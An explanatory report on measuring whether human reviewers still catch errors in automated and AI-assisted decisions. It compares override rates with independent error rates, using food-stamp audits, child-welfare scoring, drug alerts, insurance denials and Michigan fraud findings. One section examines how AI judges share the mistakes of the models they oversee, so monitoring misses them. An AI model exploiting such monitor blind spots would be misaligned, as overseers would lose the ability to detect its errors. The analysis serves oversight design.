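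Virginia admitted that a consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct, according to the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. If they couldn't, they were told to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers told their supervisors that these methods lacked integrity. The state admitted that a manager had pressured and intimidated them into using the methods anyway, and the reviewers said this included threats to fire them.

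USDA OIG reported that Wisconsin, which settled for nearly $7 million, had left verifying information out of documents it made available to USDA. Federal reviewers were supposed to check the state's findings, but the state had chosen what went into the files they worked from. Mississippi later had to repay $5 million, and by then six other states that used the same consultant had repaid $41 million, according to the Northside Sun. The consultant and her company agreed to pay $751,571 to resolve allegations that they had caused states to submit false data, according to the Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*.

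States had a financial reason to find fewer errors. Between 2004 and the audit, USDA paid them more than $220 million in bonuses for low or improved error rates and charged them almost $27 million in penalties. One state's SNAP director told the inspector general that bias was bound to follow when states competed for bonus money. USDA suspended its annual error-rate reporting after identifying concerns in 2014, and later acknowledged "unacceptable bias" in the process in its *SNAP QC Update*.

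### The present rules and the new stakes

The inspector general recommended that USDA consider having its own staff or a third party do all the reviews. As of July 2026, states still do the first review, under tighter rules in eCFR's *Performance Reporting System*. A reviewer must not have taken part in the decision, discussed it with staff who did, or known anyone in the case. USDA must approve a consultant's proposal before the state signs a contract, and its officials may attend any training session unannounced. If a state discusses a sampled case with a consultant, it must record what they said and let USDA take part. USDA also has access to the states' computer records, so it no longer has to rely on the documents a state chooses to send. USDA must bar anyone who knowingly submits false information.

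These rules address the consultants' methods more thoroughly than the states' conflict of interest. Federal reviewers recheck up to 400 cases per state, but they start from the state's review records, so their judgement is not blind. They also draw those cases from reviews the state has completed, which leaves out any case the state dropped, although USDA does inspect each state's sampling procedures.

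WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that states with error rates of at least 6 per cent could have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost of benefits from October 2027. The federal government now covers that cost in full. Nebraska's latest rate was 5.9 per cent. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would pay $50 million more with a rate of 6.1 per cent than with a rate of 5.9 per cent.

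According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), states may qualify for a delay if their error rate multiplied by 1.5 is at least 20 per cent, which means an error rate of about 13.3 per cent or more. A state just below that threshold could therefore gain from a higher error rate. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* cites press reports from New Mexico and a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland as signs of this risk. The institute is campaigning to abolish the delay, and the Maryland claim is only an allegation.

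The institute also reports that preliminary error rates for 2026 are lower than those for 2025 in 38 states and the District of Columbia. Some of the decline probably reflects fewer actual errors. Indiana, for example, has funded 65 posts for a team that reviews extra cases before authorising benefits. Correcting cases before sampling reduces the true error rate, while reducing errors only in the sampled cases lowers just the reported rate. Either would lower a state's preliminary figure, so the falling rates are ambiguous, like a falling override rate.

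### When another AI is the judge

An AI judge has no bonus at stake, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI it is judging. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a second AI decides them again, and the office counts every disagreement as an error by the first. Each AI is wrong in 100 cases.

| | Errors independent | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, so the judge misses the error | 10 | 50 |
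| Only the AI wrong, so the judge finds the error | 90 | 50 |
| Only the judge wrong, so it flags a correct decision | 90 | 50 |
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Share of the AI's errors missed | 10% | 50% |
| Error rate that the office would report | 18% | 10% |

When half of the errors are shared, the judge misses half of the AI's errors and wrongly flags an equal number of correct decisions, so the office still reports the correct error rate of 10 per cent. But the office would get the catch rate wrong if it used these judgements to decide which overrides were correct.

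Error consistency, a measure of how many mistakes two systems share, compares how often they are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two systems are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they would both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so their expected agreement is 0.82 and k is zero. If they share half of their errors, their observed agreement is 0.90 and k is 0.44.

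Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option. They then had nine language models, without access to the correct answers, mark other models' written answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored against known answers, the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent right and Llama 51 per cent.

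Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that choosing a judge from a different company helps less than an office might expect. On one leaderboard, where each question had four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The 60 per cent figure leaves out the questions that the judge gets right, so it is not the share of an AI's errors that a judge would miss.

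Both groups of researchers found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, better AI judges will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will match those of the AI they are judging. The studies relied heavily on multiple-choice questions and tested models that are now old, so an appeals office can't use the results to estimate how many errors today's systems would share on its cases.

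Kim and colleagues also found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. An office that upgraded its AI but kept the old judge could therefore miss some of the improvement.

### The case for AI judges

AI judges are still worth using despite these problems, because human judgement is slow and expensive and an AI judge can read every case. It can also help an office choose which cases people should re-review. Suppose an AI judge reads all 9,600 accepted decisions from the agency's audit and flags 600. People then re-review a random 200 of the flagged decisions and a random 500 of the others, without knowing which were flagged.

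| | Flagged by the AI judge | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted decisions | 600 | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| Re-reviewed by people | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Errors that people found | 96 | 16 | 112 |
| Estimated errors in all accepted decisions | 288 | 288 | 576 |

The AI judge found only half of the escaped errors, but the human sample of unflagged decisions revealed the other half. The estimate of 576 is therefore unbiased as long as the people are right, however many errors the judge shares with the AI. Shared errors do make the estimate less precise. Its 95 per cent margin of error is about 140 either way, compared with about 160 if people had re-reviewed 700 random accepted decisions without a judge. If the 600 flagged decisions had included nine-tenths of the errors, the margin would have been about 65.

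Skipping the human sample is riskier. In a Kenyan medical study, ratings by AI showed larger gains from an AI tool than ratings by physicians did. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each combination of judge and model against known answers, so an office should repeat the human check whenever it replaces the judge or the model.

### Finding people who can still check

Human checks take a lot of staff time even with this help. At an hour per case, as before, 700 cases take 700 hours. The office need not check more cases as the AI does more work, because a random sample of 700 is almost as informative about 100,000 similar decisions as about 10,000. It does need to check more if the AI takes on new kinds of decision and the office wants a separate error rate for each.

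The experts who would do the audit often also do the everyday reviewing, so growing volume puts more pressure on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that regular contributors to open-source AI projects submitted a median of 183 per cent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detected AI use, but the share they reviewed from accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent.

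Some of those experts may also be losing the ability to judge the work unaided. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first had produced. These are two people's impressions, but the paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. An appeals office could guard against this by having each referee decide a small share of cases without a draft.

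Outside experts are an alternative, but they need access to confidential files. Removing names and addresses may be enough for some cases, but in others the identifying details are part of the evidence. An office that uses another company's AI as a judge may also have to send that company its claimants' records. Confidentiality can also make an audit harder to act on. USDA's inspector general left officials' names and case details out of the 2015 report to protect privacy, and the Food and Nutrition Service complained that it couldn't follow up some of the findings. The inspector general offered to supply the details separately.

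### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing the people responsible for AI-assisted work, as well as the work itself, at companies developing the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study its code and records. They would then question the people responsible, at short notice, in something like an oral examination lasting perhaps ninety minutes. The people being questioned could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

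Contributors would have to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made particular decisions, but not why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry knows. At least one of them would have to understand each important part, and the auditors would look for evidence that someone understood it when the team approved the work, not just by the time of the meeting. If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem.

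The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share r of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5 per cent would. Samples of this size can detect a problem but are too small to measure the failure rate precisely.

In an appeals office, an auditor could pick a determination a referee had signed and ask the referee to explain it from the original evidence. A referee who couldn't probably hadn't checked the draft properly. But referees can understand a decision and still be wrong about it, or sign a correct draft without reading it, so the results wouldn't replace the AI error rate or the catch rate.

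Nobody has piloted the proposal. Few people have the expertise to audit advanced AI research, and auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to employees', but neither commitment covers testing what staff understand. The proposal would protect contributors from punishment if they failed, to discourage cramming and cheating. But a failure would still delay their employer's release, so the employer would have a reason to coach staff, much as states had a reason to coach their reviewers.

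## Cases in which both rates were measured

Organisations seldom publish an override rate alongside an independent error rate, and when they do, part of the table of outcomes is usually missing. The five cases below come from child welfare, hospital prescribing, health insurance, primary care and unemployment benefits. Only the child-welfare and primary-care systems used AI or a model trained on past cases. The prescribing alerts and the unemployment system followed fixed rules, and people and software together made the insurance decisions.

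### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, produced by a statistical model trained on the county's past cases. The model estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

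After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so the model had calculated some scores from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen up to December 2017. They left out calls that the county had to investigate by law and families it was already investigating, because staff had no decision to make in those cases. The fault gave them a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to wrong advice, since researchers could not ethically plant such errors in a working child-protection system.

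Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that carried the label, so they overrode it 34 per cent of the time. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases that should not have carried it, so they caught 43 per cent of the wrong labels.

Staff followed 66 per cent of all labels and 57 per cent of the wrong ones. Comparing these figures slightly understates how well staff told right labels from wrong ones, because the 66 per cent includes the wrong labels. The false-override rate, which is the share of correct labels that staff overrode, depends on how many labels were wrong. If a fifth were wrong, staff overrode about 32 per cent of the correct ones. The error rate minus the override rate would then be minus 14 points, although staff followed more than half of the wrong labels. If the county had fixed the fault and staff had kept overriding correct labels at the same rate, the override rate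 would have fallen only from 34 to 32 per cent, and a manager watching it would hardly have noticed the repair.

Staff had good reasons to override correct labels, because they also considered what the caller said, any recent investigation and the resources available. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it lacked the resources to investigate more. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers can trust a score and still decide that something else matters more in a particular case.

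The fault also made some high-risk cases look safe, and staff handled these better. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often whatever removal score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. A log of overridden labels would contain none of these corrections, because there was no label to override.

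De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well partly because they could still see the correct information in the county's records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They leave open whether workers hired later would do as well. Staff may also have corrected for the fault without noticing it, by judging the call and the records as they always had.

The main limit is that the study measured correctness against the score the model should have given, not the child's true risk. A label could therefore be right or wrong about a child whether or not it was calculated correctly. Some inputs also differed on recalculation because facts, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, had changed since the call, so the standard includes a little hindsight.

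Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that staff were picking out families who needed help. But the comparison covers only the families they chose to investigate, so it has the selective-labels problem. It also records another official's decision, not what later happened to the child.

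### Drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department

The emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul uses prescribing software that warns physicians about doses, allergies, age and kidney function. The software follows fixed rules and is not AI. Its warnings appear as text beside the order, and physicians can continue without responding. Researchers judged each warning against the patient's condition, which gives a figure closer to a true error rate.

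In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records for 382 alerts from August 2019 to June 2020. They judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the physician had responded properly.

| | Physician overrode | Physician followed | Reviewers could not judge the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert inappropriate | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
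| Alert valid | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 355 | 21 | 6 | 382 |

Of all the alerts, 92.7 per cent were inappropriate, and physicians overrode 92.9 per cent, so the error and override rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Physicians overrode at least 96 per cent of the inappropriate alerts, which is an excellent catch rate, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 valid ones (54 per cent). Overriding a valid alert is the dangerous mistake in this setting, because the patient may get the wrong dose. These false overrides barely affected the overall override rate because they made up only 4 per cent of all alerts.

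Many overrides were missing from the log. The researchers sampled 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as followed. In the patients' records, they found that physicians had often deleted an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The researchers counted these cases as overrides too, so physicians had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed.

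Earlier studies at the hospital had used the log alone. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors across the hospital overrode 61.9 per cent of 2.7 million alerts between July 2016 and December 2017. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found a rate of 63.8 per cent in the emergency department over the same 18 months. The second study's rule for identifying overrides agreed with two clinicians' judgements 95 per cent of the time. But the rule was based only on whether a physician had changed the order after the alert, so validating it would not show how often the same drug was ordered again later.

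The rise from 61.9 to 92.9 per cent does not mean that physicians had become more careless, because the later study defined an override differently, covered only the emergency department, and took place after the hospital had switched to a different database of drug rules. The researchers also deliberately chose 20 alerts that physicians frequently overrode, so 92.9 per cent is not the override rate for all the department's alerts.

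The equal sampling probably makes physicians look better than they were at heeding valid alerts. Almost half of the sample came from alerts logged as followed, and that group included nearly all of the valid alerts that physicians heeded. If 64 per cent of these alerts were logged as overridden, as in the whole department in the earlier period, weighting the sample to match would give an error rate of 93 per cent, an override rate of 95 per cent and a false-override rate of about 64 per cent. The researchers chose these 20 alerts because physicians overrode them so often, so the real false-override rate could be higher still.

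Even the unweighted 54 per cent is very imprecise. It depends on 28 alerts, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 35 to 72 per cent. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal before settling their differences by discussion. Cohen's kappa was 0.47 for whether the alert was valid and 0.28 for whether the physician's response was appropriate, far below the values in other studies of prescribing alerts. Valid alerts were so rare that a few misjudgements would matter. If the reviewers wrongly accepted 3 per cent of inappropriate alerts as valid, about 11 of the 28 would not have been valid, and physicians may have been right to ignore them.

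### Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Many require a doctor to get approval, called prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal, and the insurer may overturn its denial. An overturned denial is an override in the broad sense that a later reviewer rejected the original decision. The published rates cannot be used as error rates for an AI, because people and software both contribute to these decisions and the rates do not separate the two.

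The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had outside experts re-examine a random sample of 247 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimates that 13.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3) of the insurers' 12,273 denials that week were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and so would probably have been approved under the government's own plan.

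Insurers had corrected few of these mistakes. An estimated 2.8 per cent of all denials met the coverage rules and were reversed within three months, which the inspector general rounded to 3 per cent. This figure corresponds to *hE*, the errors caught as a share of all decisions. The full override rate would also include any reversals of correct denials. Dividing 2.8 by 13.3 gives a catch rate of 21 per cent, and subtracting 2.8 from 13.3 shows that about 10.5 per cent of denials were uncorrected errors.

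Insurers reversed every sampled denial that was appealed and whose original request had met the coverage rules. Most of the other denials of requests that met the rules stood because nobody appealed, so the appeal reviewers were not the main weak point. Even a successful appeal could delay care. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that the original request had already justified.

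The expert review process probably made the error estimate too low. If one physician decided that a treatment was unnecessary, the denial counted as correct. If the physician decided it was necessary, the case went to a panel of three. Apparently correct denials therefore usually missed the second review that possible errors got. The experts who checked the paperwork were also not blind, since they started from the rule that the insurer had cited.

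The standard was also in dispute. For example, some insurers had required an X-ray before a more advanced scan, although Medicare's rules did not. The inspector general could not tell whether the agency that runs Medicare would consider such extra conditions improper. The 13 per cent is therefore the share of denied requests that met Medicare's rules, not the share that were unlawfully denied.

The next study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), used appeals instead of a random sample. It found that 19 insurers denied 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of the appealed denials. The insurers covered 29.3 million people, about 86 per cent of Medicare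 Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026).

For every 10,000 requests, insurers would have denied 1,200. Patients and doctors would have appealed 216 of these denials, and insurers would have overturned about 205. Those 205 overturned denials are about 95% of the appeals, 17% of the denials and 2% of the requests.

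| Denominator | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed denials | 216 | 95% |
| All denials | 1,200 | 17% |
| All requests | 10,000 | 2% |

None of these is an independent error rate. Even if every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the 984 denials that nobody appealed could have been all correct or all wrong, so anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent of denials could have been errors. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some of them will have been too ill to do so or will not have known how.

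An overturned denial may not have been wrong when the insurer made it, because an appeal can add new evidence. The inspector general still concluded that such a high rate meant insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and that it raised concerns about denials nobody appealed. Both conclusions are reasonable, and neither requires assuming that 95 per cent of all denials were wrong. America's Health Insurance Plans, which represents insurers, responded sharply to the findings, Connole reported.

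It would be a mistake to read the two studies as evidence that wrongful denials rose from 13 to 95 per cent.

| | 2022 report | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Denials issued | One week in June 2019 | June 2024 |
| Type of care | All types needing prior authorisation | Admission to skilled nursing facilities |
| Denials judged | A random sample | The 18% that patients or doctors appealed |
| Who judged them | Outside experts | The insurers themselves |
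| Result | 13% met Medicare's coverage rules | 95% overturned |

Selection alone can produce a large difference between the two rates. The inspector general had earlier found that insurers overturned about 75 per cent of appealed denials in 2014 to 2016, including refusals to pay for care already given. In the random sample from 2019, only 13 per cent of the denied requests met the coverage rules. The two figures cover different years and types of decision, but the gap is what one would expect if people mostly appealed the denials they had a good chance of reversing.

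Denial and overturn rates also vary with the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that insurers deny requests for care after a hospital stay much more often than requests in general. Within that category, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers overturned 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation in the same month. The rate for rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 per cent between insurers. An insurer at 14 per cent may have made better initial decisions or been more reluctant to admit mistakes.

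Denials are also only part of an insurer's decisions. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 5 per cent of all requests for prior authorisation. If 13 per cent of those denials were wrong, about 0.7 per cent of all requests were wrongly denied. The overall error rate also includes requests that insurers approved but should have refused, and neither study measured those.

### Ignored alerts at Penda Health

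At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool checks clinicians' decisions and shows a red alert if it finds a potentially serious problem. The clinician can change the decision or ignore the alert, and ignoring it counts as overriding the AI. Penda and OpenAI studied the tool in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics and published their results in 2025. Some clinicians could see the alerts, while for others the tool ran without showing them.

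Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits that ended with a red alert still in place fell from 35–40 per cent to about 20 per cent. It stayed near 40 per cent among clinicians who could not see them. In a sample of visits, 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

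These results fit earned trust better than blind obedience. If clinicians had been following bad alerts, the physicians would probably have found more mistakes in the clinicians' work. But the ratings cover the clinicians' final decisions, not the AI's alerts, so they don't show how many alerts were wrong. A clinician who ignored a bad alert and one who never received an alert could both get a perfect rating. We therefore can't use these figures to calculate the AI's error rate or the gap between it and the override rate.

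The figure for ignored alerts also counts visits instead of alerts. Suppose at first 45 of every 100 visits trigger a red alert and clinicians resolve the alert in 5, leaving 40 visits with an ignored alert. Later, 35 visits trigger one and clinicians resolve 15, leaving 20. The share of visits with an ignored alert has halved, but the share of alerts that clinicians ignore has fallen only from 89 to 57 per cent. The rest of the improvement comes from clinicians triggering fewer alerts, perhaps because they have learned from earlier ones.

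OpenAI had an interest in the result. Its model powered the tool, and its staff helped write the study. Hiding which clinicians had the tool reduced the risk that this interest would influence the physicians' ratings, but not the risk that it would influence how the researchers designed the study or presented its results.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used an automated system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The system decided some cases by itself and passed others to staff. After a lawsuit and pressure from Congress, the agency reviewed the cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed.

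| | Decided by computer | Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

In the cases decided by computer, no person reviewed the findings before they took effect, so the override rate at that stage was zero, 85 percentage points below the error rate. By the agency's own later standard, about 34,200 wrong findings took effect.

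The 44 per cent is harder to interpret because it is the error rate of findings that remained after staff had become involved, not of the computer's original suspicions. The review included only people who had received a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often staff overrode the computer or what share of its errors they caught.

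The difference between 85 and 44 per cent is consistent with either very good or very bad human review. Suppose the computer was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases it referred, as it was in those it decided alone, and that investigators never cleared anyone who was guilty. To reduce the error rate among the remaining findings to 44 per cent, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people, a catch rate of 86 per cent. But the computer may have referred a different kind of case, in which it was wrong only 44 per cent of the time. Investigators could then have approved every accusation and caught no errors.

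Some evidence suggests that staff and software made the same mistake. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72 per cent of reversals to cases in which the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost their job and then claimed benefits. Those wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so the person appears to have been working while claiming. An investigator who relied on the same average would probably have agreed with the computer.

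According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 per cent is therefore an error rate for findings of fraud, and the rate for findings of overpayment would be much lower.

The early results were also higher than the final ones. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 per cent for computer-decided cases after the state had reviewed 22,427 of them. For cases with staff involvement, the reversal rate fell from 47.5 per cent after 14,454 reviews, as given in the progress report, to 44 per cent in the end. If the 22,427 cases were all among the final 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 75 per cent of the rest. Evidently, either the first cases reviewed were not a random sample or the agency had changed how it grouped or judged cases.

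The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and there is no indication that its reviewers were blind to the original findings. Its incentives differed from those of the states that had hidden food stamp errors. It had new leaders, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) announces a settlement with claimants and describes the review of about 50,000 cases. The agency therefore had reasons to be generous with reversals, though they also required it to refund more than $20.8 million.

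The final review left out 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process. Judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of all the agency's appealed decisions in the year to September 2016. That figure includes decisions that weren't about fraud, and the hearings often brought out facts that the agency had not seen, so it can't be used to check either the 85 or the 44 per cent.

Since August 2015, trained staff have made all of the agency's fraud findings. The earlier reversal rate in cases involving staff is a reason to test these findings too, rather than assume that human review has solved the problem.

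### Which cases follow the rates over time

None of the five cases tracks both the override rate and the AI error rate over time. The Penda study comes closest, since it tracked ignored alerts over time and had physicians rate the care given. But its published error comparison is between clinicians who had the tool and clinicians who didn't. It doesn't measure the AI's errors or compare earlier months with later ones.

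The Seoul hospital has a record of overrides over time but only one later check of whether alerts were valid. Cha and colleagues found that doctors' override rates were on average 4.9 points higher in the last six months of their study than in the first 12 months. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which suggests fatigue. But the researchers did not assess whether the alerts were appropriate, so they could not establish whether doctors had become worse at recognising valid ones.

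The Allegheny, Medicare Advantage and Michigan figures do not show how the rates changed over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared Allegheny County's decisions before and after it introduced the tool, but they combined all the wrong labels from the following 17 months into a single rate. The two Medicare Advantage studies are five years apart and measure different things. Michigan's two reversal rates describe different groups of cases from the same period.

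## What a widening gap shows

The gap, E − O, widens over time when overrides fall faster than the AI's errors or errors grow faster than overrides. Reviewers may have stopped checking properly, as managers would probably suspect, but there are other possible causes. The gap equals the escape rate minus the share of decisions that are false overrides, so a rise of two points could mean two points more escaped errors, two points fewer false overrides, or some of each.

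The table gives the main patterns. It assumes that the false-override rate stays about the same unless the last column mentions it.

| Override rate, O | AI error rate, E | Catch rate, h | Escape rate | Gap, E − O | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Falls | Falls | Earned trust |
| Falls | Steady | Falls | Rises | Widens | Eroding scrutiny, if the errors are comparable |
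| Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises | Widens | A better AI with weaker review, or errors that are harder to spot |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Harder remaining errors, or less checking of an AI that needs less |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady | Widens | Fewer false overrides |
| Rises | Rises | Steady | Rises | Widens | A worse AI or harder cases, with the same scrutiny |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | Rises | Steady | Eroding scrutiny, hidden by more false overrides |

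Suppose the appeals office's AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and referees catch 80 per cent of its errors. Training then teaches them to overturn fewer sound drafts, and their false-override rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent. The override rate drops from 11.6 to 8.9 per cent, and the gap goes from −1.6 to 1.1 points. The referees have become better at their job, and they miss no more errors than before.

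The gap also widens if the AI takes on harder work. Suppose the office starts using it for a more complicated type of claim and the error rate triples, from 5 to 15 per cent. If referees still catch 80 per cent of errors and override 2 per cent of correct drafts, the override rate rises from 5.9 to 13.7 per cent, but the gap widens by about two points. The escape rate also triples, which is a serious problem even though the referees are as careful as before.

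A steady gap can be just as misleading. If the error rate stays at 10 per cent while the catch rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent and the false-override rate rises from 2 to 5.3 per cent, the override rate stays at 9.8 per cent. The gap doesn't change, but the escape rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

A widening gap doesn't by itself show that reviewers are checking the AI's work less carefully. The case is much stronger if blind re-review also finds that more errors are getting past reviewers and that they are catching a smaller share of them. Even then, the cause may be a change in the kinds of errors the AI makes.

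### Harder remaining errors

As an AI improves, its obvious errors may disappear first. Suppose that at first 8 per cent of its decisions contain obvious errors and 2 per cent contain subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 40 per cent of the subtle ones. A new version makes far fewer obvious errors but just as many subtle ones.

| | Share of decisions at first | Share of decisions later | Share caught at first | Share caught later |
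|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 8% | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Subtle errors | 2% | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| All errors | 10% | 3% | 80% | 57% |
| Escaped errors | 2.0% | 1.3% | | |

The overall catch rate falls by 23 points because subtle errors grow from a fifth of the total to two-thirds, although reviewers are exactly as good as before at catching each kind of error. Reviewers miss fewer errors in total, so the gap would widen in this example only if false overrides also fell.

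The office should calculate the catch rate separately for each kind of error. Here it would find 90 per cent for obvious errors and 40 per cent for subtle ones in both periods, and conclude that scrutiny hadn't changed. If it wants a single figure, it can apply the later catch rates to the original mix of errors, which gives 80 per cent again. But if reviewers now caught only 70 per cent of obvious errors and 25 per cent of subtle ones, the adjusted figure would be 61 per cent, and the office would have good evidence that scrutiny had weakened.

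Whoever sorts the errors must not know which ones the reviewers caught. Otherwise they will be tempted to call the missed ones subtle, and any decline in the catch rate will look like the result of harder errors. Another method is to slip a few of last year's wrong drafts into this year's queue. As long as the reviewers don't remember the cases, a lower catch rate can't be due to harder errors, because the errors are the same. Both methods need enough errors of each kind to measure the catch rate precisely.

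The gap can also widen when errors become harder to catch. In the earlier example of an office whose AI improved while its escapes rose, the error rate fell from 10 to 6 per cent and the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent. Reviewers who caught 90 per cent of obvious errors and 40 per cent of subtle ones throughout would produce those catch rates if obvious errors fell from 8 to 2.4 per cent of decisions and subtle ones rose from 2 to 3.6 per cent. The gap widened by 1.6 points, of which only 0.4 came from more escaped errors and the other 1.2 from fewer false overrides.

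### Errors that reviewers rarely see

A more accurate AI also gives reviewers less reason to expect a mistake. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied the effect of rarity by asking people to look for tools in images of objects against a noisy background. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

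Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar difference among specialists who read mammograms, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12 per cent of the same cancers when they read a set in which cancer was common. The difficulty of the cancers therefore can't explain the difference, though the two settings may have differed in other ways. If an office tests its reviewers on a set of drafts in which half contain errors, they will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in their ordinary work.

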